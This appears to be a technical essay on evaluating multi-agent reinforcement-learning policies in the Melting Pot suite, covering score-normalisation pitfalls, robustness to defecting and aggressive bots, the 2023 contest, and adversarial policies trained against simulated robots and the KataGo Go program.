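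| Collaborative Cooking (four maps) | A partner that never moves |

The overlap is probably not a coincidence, because Leibo and colleagues give two reasons why exploiters fail, and both apply to hostile or selfish co-players. First, strong opponents are hard to learn from. In self-play all agents start out incompetent and improve together, but an exploiter meets fully trained opponents in its first episode and may lose so badly whatever it does that it can't tell better actions from worse ones. Second, exploiters are selfish, so where several focal players have to cooperate, a group of exploiters falls into the same dilemma as any other self-interested learners. Leibo and colleagues suggest rewarding exploiters for the focal group's return in such games, which might give a better upper bound.

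Both kinds of failure can produce a perfect score for a poor result. In the 2021 version of King of the Hill, the exploiter and the random agent both averaged −990.6 against the V-MPO spawn campers. The V-MPO focal team lost more than it won, but its return of −155.9 was the best of any agent Leibo and colleagues tried, so it scored 1.0. If they had added an algorithm that broke even, the V-MPO team's score would have dropped to 0.84 without any change in how it played.

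In the 2021 version of Clean Up, when three free riders joined, the exploiters averaged 0.0. The V-MPO policies trained on the group's reward did best, with 28.4 points, and also received a normalised score of 1.0. Anyone who saw only that score would conclude that the free riders did this group no harm, but its return was 85% lower than in self-play.

A good score can be possible in a scenario even when the exploiter trained on it fails. In Melting Pot 2.0's two-player rock-paper-scissors game, exploiters trained with the standard algorithm were no better than random on five scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues trained replacements with OPRE, and these did well. Trying several learning algorithms and keeping the best result takes extra training, but that is a smaller problem than misreading the scores of every policy tested afterwards.

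### When random play is a bad zero

The bottom of the scale can mislead too. In Coins, random play is disastrous, because the players keep taking each other's coins and lose 2 points each time. Agapiou and colleagues report a large negative return for the random agent, around zero for mutual defection and a large positive return for mutual cooperation. With invented values of −200 for random play, 0 for mutual defection and 60 for the best agent, a policy that always defects gets

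(0 − (−200)) / (60 − (−200)) = 200 / 260 ≈ 0.77.

A policy that had begun to cooperate and earned 6 points would get 0.79. On a scale that starts at mutual defection, that policy would get 0.1 and the one that earned only the mutual-defection payoff would get 0. The first scale makes both policies look fairly good and hides the only difference that matters, which is that one has begun to cooperate. Agapiou and colleagues discovered the distortion by watching the agents play. The scores looked strong, but none of the agents had learned to cooperate.

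The choice of lower bound also matters outside multi-agent research. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) examines ProcGen, a set of single-player games that test learned policies on new levels. Scores are usually scaled so that zero is the return of a policy trained without being able to see the game. On new levels in one of these games, CoinRun, a uniformly random policy scores −0.34 and a trained policy scores 0.14. If random play were the zero, the trained policy would score 0.36. Both scores are correct and describe the same policy, so a reader who compares them without checking the bounds will be misled.

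In a test with defectors, the most informative zero point for the score is often the return from mutual defection, because no developer would deploy a policy that plays at random. In a test with attackers, it might be the return of a policy that doesn't try to defend itself.

### High scores that don't show robustness

Even with a sound upper bound, a score measures only how well a policy does against the bots in that scenario. If the bots always cooperate, the best response is usually to exploit them. The following are invented returns for playing Coins with a partner that takes only its own coins.

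| Focal policy | Own coins taken | Partner's coins taken | Focal return | Partner's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only its own colour | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Takes every coin | 30 | 20 | 50 | −30 |

In the second row, the partner collects 10 coins and loses 40 points through theft. The thief ranks first by focal return, but the partner's return shows the harm. The scenario does not test whether the thief could protect itself from another thief.

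A score below 1 is not necessarily a weakness either. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy against an unconditional cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect every time, but the focal player cannot know what kind of partner it has. If it defects once to test the partner and the partner never forgives, it loses the benefits of cooperation for the rest of the episode. A policy that cooperates until its partner defects will score lower than the exploiter against an unconditional cooperator, but it may still be the most sensible policy for a player that faces all the scenarios without knowing in advance which one it is in.

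Some high scores are due to the bots' work. In one Clean Up scenario, three focal players join four bots that clean the river and hardly eat. The self-interested V-MPO policies, which earned nothing in self-play, averaged 280.5 with these bots. They had learned only to eat apples, which is the right behavior when the bots do the cleaning.

An agent may also score well by staying out of the way. In Collaborative Cooking, Agapiou and colleagues found that the random agent did better than any other agent alongside skilled chefs, because the trained policies got in the chefs' way. In the 2021 returns for the map with an impassable counter, where one focal player joins three competent bots, the random agent averaged 198.6, the exploiter 268.9 and the worst trained policy 125.0. Random play therefore gets a normalised score of 0.51 and the worst trained policy gets 0, so a middling score in that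 scenario is not evidence that a policy can cook.

A researcher can check for both effects by putting a motionless agent in the focal slot. If it scores nearly as well as the trained policy, the bots probably account for most of the return.

### Means, worst scenarios and losses

Melting Pot's summary charts average the normalised scores over all of a game's scenarios, so the result depends on how many scenarios cover each problem. In version 2.0, only one of Clean Up's nine scenarios contains committed free riders, so a group that fails completely against them loses at most 0.11 from its average. In Territory: Rooms, two of the four scenarios contain aggressors and the other two contain bots that do nothing, so a policy with no defence could average 0.5.

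Two alternatives to the mean are the return in the worst scenario and the loss, which is how much lower the return is with aggressors than in an otherwise similar test without them. The invented returns below show that the three measures can each rank a different policy first.

| Policy | Harmless visitor | Greedy visitor | Aggressive visitor | Mean | Worst | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 200 | 170 | 20 | 130 | 20 | 180 |
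| Guarded | 140 | 120 | 115 | 125 | 115 | 25 |
| Idle | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The peaceful policy has the highest mean only because two of the three visitors leave it alone. With a second aggressor that had the same effect, the peaceful policy's mean would fall to 102.5, below the guarded policy's 122.5. The guarded policy has the highest worst-case score. The idle policy has the smallest loss because it has no return to lose, so a loss is worth reporting only alongside the return it starts from.

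Self-play is a convenient but poor baseline for measuring how much return a policy loses to an aggressor. In the 2021 results for Territory: Rooms, the V-MPO policies trained on their own reward averaged 54.4 in self-play and 128.0 when an aggressor joined them, so their loss was negative. The returns alone don't explain the rise, and it may not be typical because it comes from one training run. Still, a poor self-play score is a strange reason to call these policies robust. A test with a harmless, unfamiliar agent gives a better baseline.

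A policy's worst scenario in raw points may simply be the one where little reward is available to anyone. Subtracting the policy's return from the exploiter's corrects for this if the exploiter is good. For the A3C policies in Territory: Rooms, this shortfall was 17.4 points with one aggressor and 246.1 among eight aggressors.

The lowest of many noisy averages is also likely to be too low. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) tested players against 43 programs, most from old tournaments. Uniformly random play cannot lose to any opponent on average, but its measured loss to its worst opponent was 9.3 points over 1,000 rounds. They attribute this partly to taking the largest of many noisy loss estimates.

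Random play also shows why worst-case loss isn't enough to judge a player. It is almost impossible to exploit, but its average return is zero even against a program that always plays rock. Lanctot and colleagues therefore subtract a player's loss to its worst opponent from its average return over all opponents. Among the ten programs with the best combined scores, PhasenBott had the third-highest average return, 232, but lost 112 to its worst opponent and came seventh overall. They weight the two parts equally but note that others may weight them differently.

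A third option is to report several points of the score distribution. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports each agent's normalised scores from percentile 0, its hardest game, to percentile 50, its median game. Readers can then see whether a low worst score is an isolated failure or one of many, and in how many games the agent earns any reward. The same curve for a set of aggressor scenarios would distinguish a policy with one gap in its defence from one that can't defend itself.

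These numbers bear on different meanings of robustness.

| Number | Meaning of robustness |
|---|---|
| Loss in focal return, compared with a harmless stranger | The policy keeps its own return |
| Normalised focal return | The policy keeps its own return, allowing for how hard the scenario is |
| Mean over scenarios | The policy keeps its own return on average, for the designer's mix of bots |
| Universalization score | The group cooperates, but only with copies of itself |
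| Background return and equality | None of the three, since they measure harm to others |
| Worst scenario | No opponent can exploit the policy, tested only on the available bots |

None of the scores directly measures whether a group keeps cooperating when unfamiliar agents join. To measure that, a researcher needs to count specific behaviours, such as the number of river squares cleaned per focal player.

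## How trained policies have fared against unfamiliar aggressors and defectors

In several of the first Melting Pot experiments, groups that had learned to cooperate lost most of their advantage when a few defectors joined them. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues published the return of every algorithm in every scenario. They trained three algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, in two ways. Self-interested policies learned from their own reward, while prosocial policies learned from the average reward of the whole group, which removes the individual's incentive to defect during training.

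Each policy trained for a billion steps, and each algorithm had one training run per game. The policies in a run learn together, so eight policies that fail in the same way count as one result. Agreement among the three algorithms is better evidence because they were trained in separate runs.

### Cooperators among defectors

Prosocial training did worse overall, which Leibo and colleagues illustrate with two games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky. The table gives the Stag Hunt returns for two of the algorithms. In both tests with bots, one focal player joins seven bots.

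| Test | A3C, self-interested | A3C, prosocial | OPRE, self-interested | OPRE, prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Seven bots that hunt stag | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| Seven bots that hunt hare | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 |

Leibo and colleagues conclude that the prosocial policies had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. The last row fits this explanation, because a player that keeps hunting stag among hare hunters earns very little. But the prosocial policies also did badly among bots that hunt stag, where cooperating is the right choice and nobody defects. Prosocial OPRE lost more than half its self-play return there.

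Part of the cause may be the lazy agent problem, in which an agent that shares the group's reward leaves others to seek out encounters. More active partners can make up for this in self-play, but a lone visitor is scored only on what it earns itself.

The Bach or Stravinsky results are weaker evidence about defectors. Two players earn points only if they choose the same option, though each prefers a different one. In one test all the bots play Bach, and the visitor does best by going along with them. Prosocial A3C's return fell from 10.2 in self-play to 1.9, while self-interested A3C's fell only from 10.8 to 8.3. The prosocial policies had trouble adopting an unfamiliar convention, which is a different weakness from being easy to exploit. Leibo and colleagues blame defectors here too, but the bots gain nothing when a visitor fails to follow their convention.

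The Prisoner's Dilemma provides a better comparison because two of its scenarios differ mainly in whether the visiting bots cooperate. In both, two bots join six focal players.

| Policies | Self-play | Two cooperators visit | Two defectors visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, self-interested | 7.1 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| A3C, prosocial | 20.0 | 13.7 | 6.3 |
| OPRE, self-interested | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| OPRE, prosocial | 22.8 | 11.9 | 6.6 |
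| V-MPO, self-interested | 7.3 | 10.8 | 7.0 |
| V-MPO, prosocial | 18.6 | 13.8 | 6.2 |

Prosocial training more than doubled the return in self-play, but two defectors erased the whole advantage. The prosocial groups also lost points when the two unfamiliar agents cooperated unconditionally. If that loss comes from the presence of unfamiliar agents alone, defection accounts for the remaining third to three fifths of the total fall, depending on the algorithm.

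It isn't clear why cooperative strangers did any harm. The random draw of focal players, which can upset a division of labour, is unlikely to be the reason, because groups of copies of one prosocial policy earned between 18.3 and 21.9, almost as much as in self-play.

Leibo and colleagues recommend that the focal players avoid the defectors and cooperate with one another. Each player keeps the same colour throughout an episode, so a policy could in principle learn who has defected. Judging by the returns, none of the prosocial policies did this well.

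The self-interested policies were also not particularly good at handling defectors. Self-interested A3C beat prosocial A3C by only 1.1 points when two defectors visited, but by 25.2 points when a single focal player joined seven unconditional cooperators. Averaging the scenarios would therefore make the self-interested policies look much more robust, even though most of their lead comes from scenarios with bots that start out cooperating.

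In Chicken, cooperating is the better reply to a committed defector, so prosocial training should hurt returns less. When three bots that mostly defect joined five focal players, the prosocial policies earned between 10.8 and 11.2 and the self-interested ones between 8.4 and 11.9. Two of the three algorithms did slightly better with prosocial training. Cooperators still lost about half of their self-play return, but defecting would not have prevented the loss.

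Clean Up is the strongest case for prosocial training, because self-interested policies never learned to keep the river clean and earned nothing in self-play. All three algorithms learned to clean when they trained on the group's reward, and earned self-play returns of 36.9 (A3C), 72.8 (OPRE) and 188.6 (V-MPO). With three free riders, those returns fell by 74% to 91%. When bots did the cleaning, prosocial V-MPO averaged 354.5, more than twelve times its return with the free riders. An average over these two scenarios would mostly measure how much the policy gained from the bots' work.

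### Apples under attack

Each Commons Harvest map in the 2021 suite has sixteen players, and successive scenarios include more bots that zap. The table shows the V-MPO returns.

| Map and training | Self-play | Two zappers | Six zappers | Twelve zappers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, self-interested | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 | no test |
| Open, prosocial | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 | no test |
| Closed, self-interested | 99.4 | 96.8 | 91.4 | 81.2 |
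| Closed, prosocial | 26.1 | 26.0 | 16.3 | 4.7 |
| Partnership, self-interested | 21.1 | 24.8 | 38.7 | 102.4 |
| Partnership, prosocial | 45.3 | 49.5 | 52.1 | 52.6 |

On the Open map, the self-interested policies kept the same score however many zappers joined, but only because their score was already low. In self-play they strip the patches so quickly that they earn about half as much as agents acting at random, which average 30.0. The prosocial policies had learned restraint, and their return fell by 63% when two of the sixteen players were over-harvesters. They still did better than the self-interested policies. With six over-harvesters they did worse, and so did the prosocial versions of the other two algorithms.

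In the 2021 results, policies defended best on the Closed map. When zappers filled twelve of the sixteen places, self-interested V-MPO policies lost 18% of their return, A3C policies 13% and OPRE policies 35%. These policies had probably faced the same threat in training, since self-interested agents fight each other for control of the rooms. Prosocial agents have less reason to learn to defend against attack, because taking a room from another player may add nothing to the group's reward. Prosocial V-MPO policies kept less than a fifth of their self-play return.

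That result supports the idea that policies keep the ability to defend themselves when their training partners keep attacking them. Self-interested training is not a remedy by itself, however, since it ruined the Open map. On the Closed map, policies benefited from having both a reason to fight and a position that one player could hold.

In Partnership, the self-interested policies earned more as the number of zappers grew, probably because the bots spend time shooting one another and every player they remove leaves more apples for the rest. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a small minority of focal players should harvest as fast as possible, since it will usually be unable to hold a room. The exploiter earned 224.4 among twelve zappers, so the V-MPO return of 102.4 is less impressive than its rise suggests.

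### Few survivors in Territory

No algorithm coped with the aggressors in Territory: Rooms when it was outnumbered.

| Policies | Self-play | One aggressor visits | Alone among eight aggressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, self-interested | 236.3 | 186.4 | 27.3 |
| A3C, prosocial | 199.4 | 160.4 | 12.9 |
| OPRE, self-interested | 220.3 | 158.0 | 6.2 |
| OPRE, prosocial | 112.2 | 70.6 | 15.3 |
| V-MPO, self-interested | 54.4 | 128.0 | 5.7 |
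| V-MPO, prosocial | 233.3 | 161.5 | 4.3 |

The highest return among eight aggressors was a tenth of the exploiter's 273.4. With one aggressor, every group except the self-interested V-MPO policies lost between a fifth and nearly two fifths of its self-play return. Prosocial training slightly reduced the loss for A3C but increased it for OPRE.

Agents trained with self-interested V-MPO held their rooms in Commons Harvest: Closed but earned almost nothing in Territory. Mistakes have different consequences in the two games because removal is permanent only in Territory. Success against attackers in one game is therefore poor evidence that an algorithm produces good defenders in general.

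Leibo and colleagues also found that bots earned more on average alongside prosocial policies than alongside self-interested ones, and usually shared the benefit fairly evenly. A developer who cares how a policy affects unfamiliar agents might accept a somewhat lower focal return in exchange. But some of those bots are defectors, and they may have gained by making the cooperators worse off.

### A different ranking in 2022

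Agapiou and colleagues repeated the baseline experiments for Melting Pot 2.0 with three training runs per game instead of one. A3C, which they renamed ACB, rose from third place in 2021 to first, while V-MPO fell from first to second and OPRE from second to third.

Their main explanation is PopArt, a component that rescales the learning signal when rewards vary greatly in size. Only V-MPO had it in 2021, and all three algorithms had it in 2022. The researchers also changed the hardware, retuned the algorithms and added many games, so they present PopArt as a hypothesis. If it is right, part of the apparent difference in social skill between the algorithms in 2021 came from how well they handled large rewards.

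Prosocial training again did worse overall, but it did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Commons Harvest: Open and Commons Harvest: Partnership. Prosocial policies were also again the only ones that learned Clean Up. The Stag Hunt result is surprising, given how badly prosocial policies had done there a year earlier.

PopArt alone probably can't explain it, because prosocial V-MPO already had PopArt in 2021 and averaged only 3.7 among hare hunters, compared with 20.8 for the self-interested version.

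Changes to the game may matter more. In the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma, only the player with the lower payoff left the map after an encounter, so a cooperator that met a defector lost a fifth of the episode as well as the points. In version 2.0, both players leave, and for a much shorter time. If the older Stag Hunt had the same rule as the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma, its cooperators lost much more when a partner defected than they do in version 2.0.

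The set of bots changed too, and the 2022 comparison averages over each game's scenarios. Prosocial policies could rank first by doing well among stag hunters and reciprocators, even if they still did poorly against hare hunters. The 2021 result also came from a single run. Retraining the policies several times with PopArt and testing them under the 2021 rules would show how much each change contributed.

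The 2021 and 2022 results for Commons Harvest: Open may not conflict. In 2021, prosocial policies were already ahead when two over-harvesters joined fourteen focal players, and fell behind only when there were six over-harvesters. The 2022 scenarios have two over-harvesters among seven players, a proportion between those in the two 2021 cases.

### The 2023 contest

Outside teams had their first large competition on these games in 2023. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that more than 600 people took part. Each team had to submit policies for the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest and Territory: Rooms.

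The organisers published 22 scenarios, including their bots, and let teams use them however they liked. They held back another 51 for the final ranking. The bots in the final ranking were therefore less unfamiliar than those in the original protocol, because teams could study similar ones in advance. Teams also received scores on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios during a ten-day practice phase and could use them to adjust their entries.

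Of the 23 teams in the final, eight beat the best Melting Pot 2.0 baseline. The organisers ran 80 episodes per scenario and found little overlap between the leading teams' confidence intervals. The differences between the submitted entries were therefore real, but a second training run with the same method might not have scored as well.

Beating the baseline also didn't require much resistance to hostile players, because only four of the 22 published scenarios listed in *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* include committed defectors or aggressors.

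| Game | Published scenarios | With committed defectors or aggressors |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 1 |
| Clean Up | 9 | 1 |
| Territory: Rooms | 4 | 2 |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 3 | 0 |

The others contain unconditional cooperators, reciprocators, and bots that take turns, do nothing, or prefer a particular berry. The hidden scenarios were variations on the same kinds, so a team could gain a lot by getting more reward from interactions with cooperative bots.

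### A winner that did not learn

The winning entry, from a team called Marlshmallows, used hand-written rules and no trained policy. In Territory: Rooms, each focal player starts by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. This helps the players recognise attackers, because any neighbour that doesn't do the same must be a bot.

The player then claims walls that are free or belong to bots, and from step 70 it breaks through walls to reach more. It treats every square that a bot could hit as an obstacle. When it can reach a bot, it tries to attack during the delay after the bot has fired. If it is hurt or has just fired, it retreats as far from the bots as it can.

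These rules make sense against an aggressor, but players following them would treat every stranger as an enemy. They would even attack the bots that do nothing, which appear in two of the four published Territory scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues describe a recording in which two focal players kill the only bot and then share out the territory. The secret signal also works only among copies of the same program, so two peaceful teams with different signals would fight each other.

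A team called monkey_king wrote more restrained rules for the same game. For the first 100 steps, its players leave quiet neighbours alone, painting their own rooms and then keeping watch. If a neighbour paints over their walls, they repaint those walls and paint over the neighbour's too. If someone starts to break in, they wait by the damaged wall and shoot the intruder once it enters. From step 100 they also take unclaimed walls next door, and from step 200 they invade a room whose walls are mostly unclaimed.

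In Clean Up, the Marlshmallows players line up at a wall to recognise one another. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners while the rest only eat. The cleaners leave to eat once enough other players are in the water. If the others are reciprocators, a little cleaning at the start can get them to do most of the cleaning. The appendix describes a recording in which focal players get a bot to start cleaning and then switch permanently to eating apples. This raises the focal return by exploiting a cooperator, but would not work against a free rider.

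In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the winner's players preferred red resources, which monkey_king describes as the ones a player collects to defect. This works well for a lone visitor among unconditional cooperators but badly when most of the other players do the same.

### What the contest score concealed

The overall ranking does not show how much teams' results varied between games. The top two teams excelled in a few games and did very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates each team's abilities from the demands of each scenario, such as whether it calls for defence. The winner had high estimates for defence, visiting an unfamiliar group and flexibility, but its estimate for the Prisoner's Dilemma was the lowest of the eight teams examined.

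These profiles are rough. The model had 51 scenarios per team, and its mean squared error in predicting the winner's scores was 0.032, compared with 0.048 for always guessing the winner's average. The high estimate for defence is therefore suggestive, but returns in the aggressor scenarios would be stronger evidence.

Teams with a high focal return often left the bots with a low return, especially when the team had written its rules by hand. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that these entries overfitted to the contest's score and failed to cooperate with strangers. The comparison doesn't separate harm to peaceful bots from losses inflicted on aggressors, but the recording from Territory and the default to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma suggest that much of the bots' loss came from exploitation.

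The organisers had assumed that trained policies would not exploit the difference between focal players and bots, and they had not allowed for hand-written rules. At least one entry with trained networks, from a team called rookie, also used a pre-set opening routine in Territory to recognise its own players. The organisers recommend ranking entries game by game, varying the hidden scenarios more and scoring more than one measure of welfare. They planned to use language-model agents in their next contest.

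Tess-v1, a team that submitted a trained entry, rewarded its agents in Allelopathic Harvest for planting red berries and for removing, or "zapping", players that planted other colours. In self-play, everybody soon planted red, and the agents forgot the value of zapping. The team then trained eight learning agents alongside eight that acted at random, and later four alongside twelve, so that there was always somebody to zap. This is a practical example of a group losing a defence it no longer needs, though the team doesn't report a controlled comparison.

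MeltingTeam found a related problem in Territory, where its agents tended to settle in their own rooms and never leave. The team first trained one agent among eight motionless ones, with an extra reward for claiming walls. It then trained two agents together, rewarding them for zapping and penalising them for being zapped. Finally, it trained three or four together, which brought only marginal improvement. Adding the published bots to training slowed the process and did not help significantly. The difficulties were partly technical, so this attempt doesn't show whether practising against realistic aggressors works.

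### Training with stored policies

Later methods try to vary training partners automatically. Ranked Policy Memory, by Qiu and colleagues, reuses earlier policies, sorted by return, as partners. At the start of some training episodes, it picks a random return level for each player and loads a policy from that level. A policy near the end of its training may then play with a beginner, a half-trained partner and a strong one in the same episode.

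In a game with attackers, a memory of past policies could help keep agents from forgetting how to defend themselves. If the agents went through an aggressive phase before settling down, the memory would still contain policies from that phase. But it can contain only behaviour that appeared during training, and it sorts policies by return, so there is no guarantee that agents will face attackers often enough to retain their defences.

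Qiu and colleagues added the memory to MAPPO, an established multi-agent algorithm, and tested it on one scenario from each of six Melting Pot games. They used three training runs for their method and four for the alternatives. They report an average improvement of around 402% over MAPPO. An average of percentages can be misleading when some baselines are close to zero, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.7 points is a gain of 600%.

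All seven bots in their Stag Hunt scenario hunt stag, so it tests whether the focal player recognises an opportunity to cooperate, not whether it resists defectors. A policy that always hunts stag would look robust.

The return in this scenario was around 14. All six kinds of policy that Leibo and colleagues trained in 2021 earned more in what appears to be the same one, from 16.4 for prosocial OPRE to 34.2 for self-interested A3C. This is not a fair comparison of the methods, because Qiu and colleagues trained for 200 million frames rather than a billion steps, and other settings may differ. Still, the gap suggests that much of the large relative gain reflects a weak baseline.

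Ranking old policies may matter less than having them as partners, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma scenario. There, the method averaged 10.56, while drawing stored policies at random averaged 9.78. With a badly chosen width for the return levels, the method's average fell to 4.24. Ranking made a much larger difference in Pure Coordination, where players need only pick the same colour. The scores there were 0.76 with ranking and 0.22 without it.

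### Changing how policies learn and adapt

Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the learning rule instead of the partners. It makes actions that benefit another player more likely when the interaction with that player has gone well so far, which encourages reciprocity. One of its test games is Commons Harvest: Open. In both Melting Pot 2.0 scenarios for that map, the visiting bots over-harvest, so a higher return with them cannot come from exploiting cooperators.

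A higher return there does not necessarily mean a better defence either. In 2021, prosocial V-MPO earned more than self-interested V-MPO with two over-harvesters present, even though they caused it to lose most of its harvest, because its own players ate less greedily. To show that a method protects the apples, a researcher would need to compare the loss caused by over-harvesters with the loss caused by harmless strangers, and record whether the focal players drove anyone away from the patches.

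More recent work has focused on policies that adjust to their co-players during the test. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) train a single agent that keeps separate memories of teammates' and opponents' behaviour. It retrieves behaviour that earned teammates high rewards and behaviour that earned opponents low rewards, and a second network uses these examples to set the parameters of the agent's policy. Another component translates the other players' observations into the agent's own point of view so that it can compare their situations with its own.

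Wang and colleagues argue that Ranked Policy Memory doesn't account enough for opponents and adapts poorly when partners change, because its library of policies is fixed. The criticism about opponents seems fair, since the method doesn't model them explicitly. The point about the library is less convincing, because the method uses the library to provide partners during training, and the policy being tested doesn't have to choose from it.

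They report that their method outperforms earlier ones on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, Overcooked-AI and Melting Pot. They classify the first two as games of pure common interest, in which the learning agents share a goal. Success in those two may show that an agent can adapt to new teammates or fight a declared enemy, but it is little evidence of how the agent would handle a partner with an incentive to defect. Only the Melting Pot results can provide evidence of that.

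Dividing the other players into teammates and opponents is hard in mixed-motive games. An aggressor in Territory looks like any other neighbour until it attacks, and a reciprocator in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be a partner in one encounter and an adversary in the next, so an agent that has to assign each player to a side may misjudge both. The method also trains one agent to fit in with others, so it is better suited to visitor mode than to testing whether a whole group can withstand an intruder. A demanding test would place the agent alone among the eight aggressors in Territory: Rooms and compare its performance with that of the same agent without its memory of opponents.

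## Attackers that are trained against the policy under test

Melting Pot's bots are fixed, so a scenario misses any weakness in a policy that its bots don't happen to expose. A researcher can search for such weaknesses by freezing the policy and training an attacker against it. The exploiters used to normalise scores are different because they train against the bots.

Researchers call the policy under attack the victim. Freezing it turns the attack into an ordinary learning problem, because a fixed player is in effect part of the environment. The attacker can learn by playing the victim many times, so it doesn't need access to the internals of the victim's network.

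### Average return, worst return and exploitability

Let U(π, b) be the expected return of policy π against opponent b. Three measures of π then differ in which opponents count.

- The average return over a population is Σ p_k · U(π, b_k), where p_k is the probability of meeting opponent b_k.
- The worst return over a set is the smallest U(π, b_k) among the opponents in that set.
- The exploitability of π in a two-player zero-sum game is v − min U(π, b), where the minimum covers every possible opponent and v is the value of the game, the most that any policy can guarantee itself.

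In the invented zero-sum game below, an opponent can make a standard attack or an unusual one. The population contains nine standard attackers for every unusual one.

| Policy | Return against standard attack | Return against odd attack | Average | Worst | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | −1 | 4/3 |
| Generalist | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Specialist with probability 1/3, otherwise generalist | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

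The specialist has by far the best average but is the easiest to exploit. If the test included only standard attackers, its worst return would also be 1, and the problem would not show up in either score. The odd attack loses to the generalist, so it is not a strong strategy in general.

In a large game, researchers can't test a policy against every possible opponent, so they train an attacker and use its result to estimate the policy's exploitability. Training may not find the best attack, so the true exploitability is at least as high as the estimate. Although a successful attack proves that the policy has a weakness, an attacker may fail only because it was trained badly.

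### A blocker that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked policies for simulated robots that wrestle, take penalty kicks or try to run past each other. The victim policies had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, in about 8 hours on four processor cores. It received a reward only at the end of an episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

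In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of episodes against the runner, while the trained attacker won 86%. The attacker stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical position. The blinded runner beat the attacker 99% of the time, but it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of episodes. The attacker's earlier wins had therefore depended on the runner seeing it. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain those wins, because blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time. Testing the runner against a motionless bot, like the ones in Territory, would not have revealed this weakness.

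The attack's success varied by victim and by type of robot. In sumo wrestling a player that falls loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of episodes against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did. Attackers were much less successful when the wrestlers were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of what they observe, though the two kinds of robot also differ in how easily they fall.

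### Beating a superhuman Go program

Those robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and more search makes it stronger.

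The attackers trained only on their own moves in games against frozen copies of KataGo. They could query its network but not see the weights, and they faced stronger versions as they improved. The first attacker trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, then ended the game by passing too. Under the scoring rules used, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained the attacker's stones.

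KataGo had trained under the same rules, but this result could still be dismissed as a quirk of scoring. The researchers therefore added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second attacker against the modified program. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

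The second attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Human amateurs can beat this attacker, just as the generalist beats the odd attack in the example above. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attacker's method from its game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

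In both studies, visible aggression would have been a poor measure of how dangerous an attacker was. The blocker on the ground hits nobody, and the first Go attacker wins by passing. Both would seem harmless if judged by a count of hostile actions, like the firing rate in Gathering. Some successful attackers do look hostile, since capturing a ring of stones is an ordinary attacking move in Go. But a designer who chooses bots by how aggressively they attack could leave out the most damaging opponents.

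### Defences that stop only the last attack

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the attacker. When Gleave and colleagues did this in the running game, the attacker's win rate fell from about 87% to around 10%. They then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original attacker had. The new attackers won by tripping the runner instead of confusing it, so the defence had at least forced them to make contact.

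In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. In one test after this change, the original attacker won none of 50 games. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied later versions of this defence and two others. They wanted a program that would avoid blunders no human would make, take a lot of computation to attack, and overcome its weaknesses by searching more. One of the other two defences ran nine rounds of training an attacker and then retraining the victim. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer.

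| Defence | New attacker | Positions searched per move by the victim | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Captures a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
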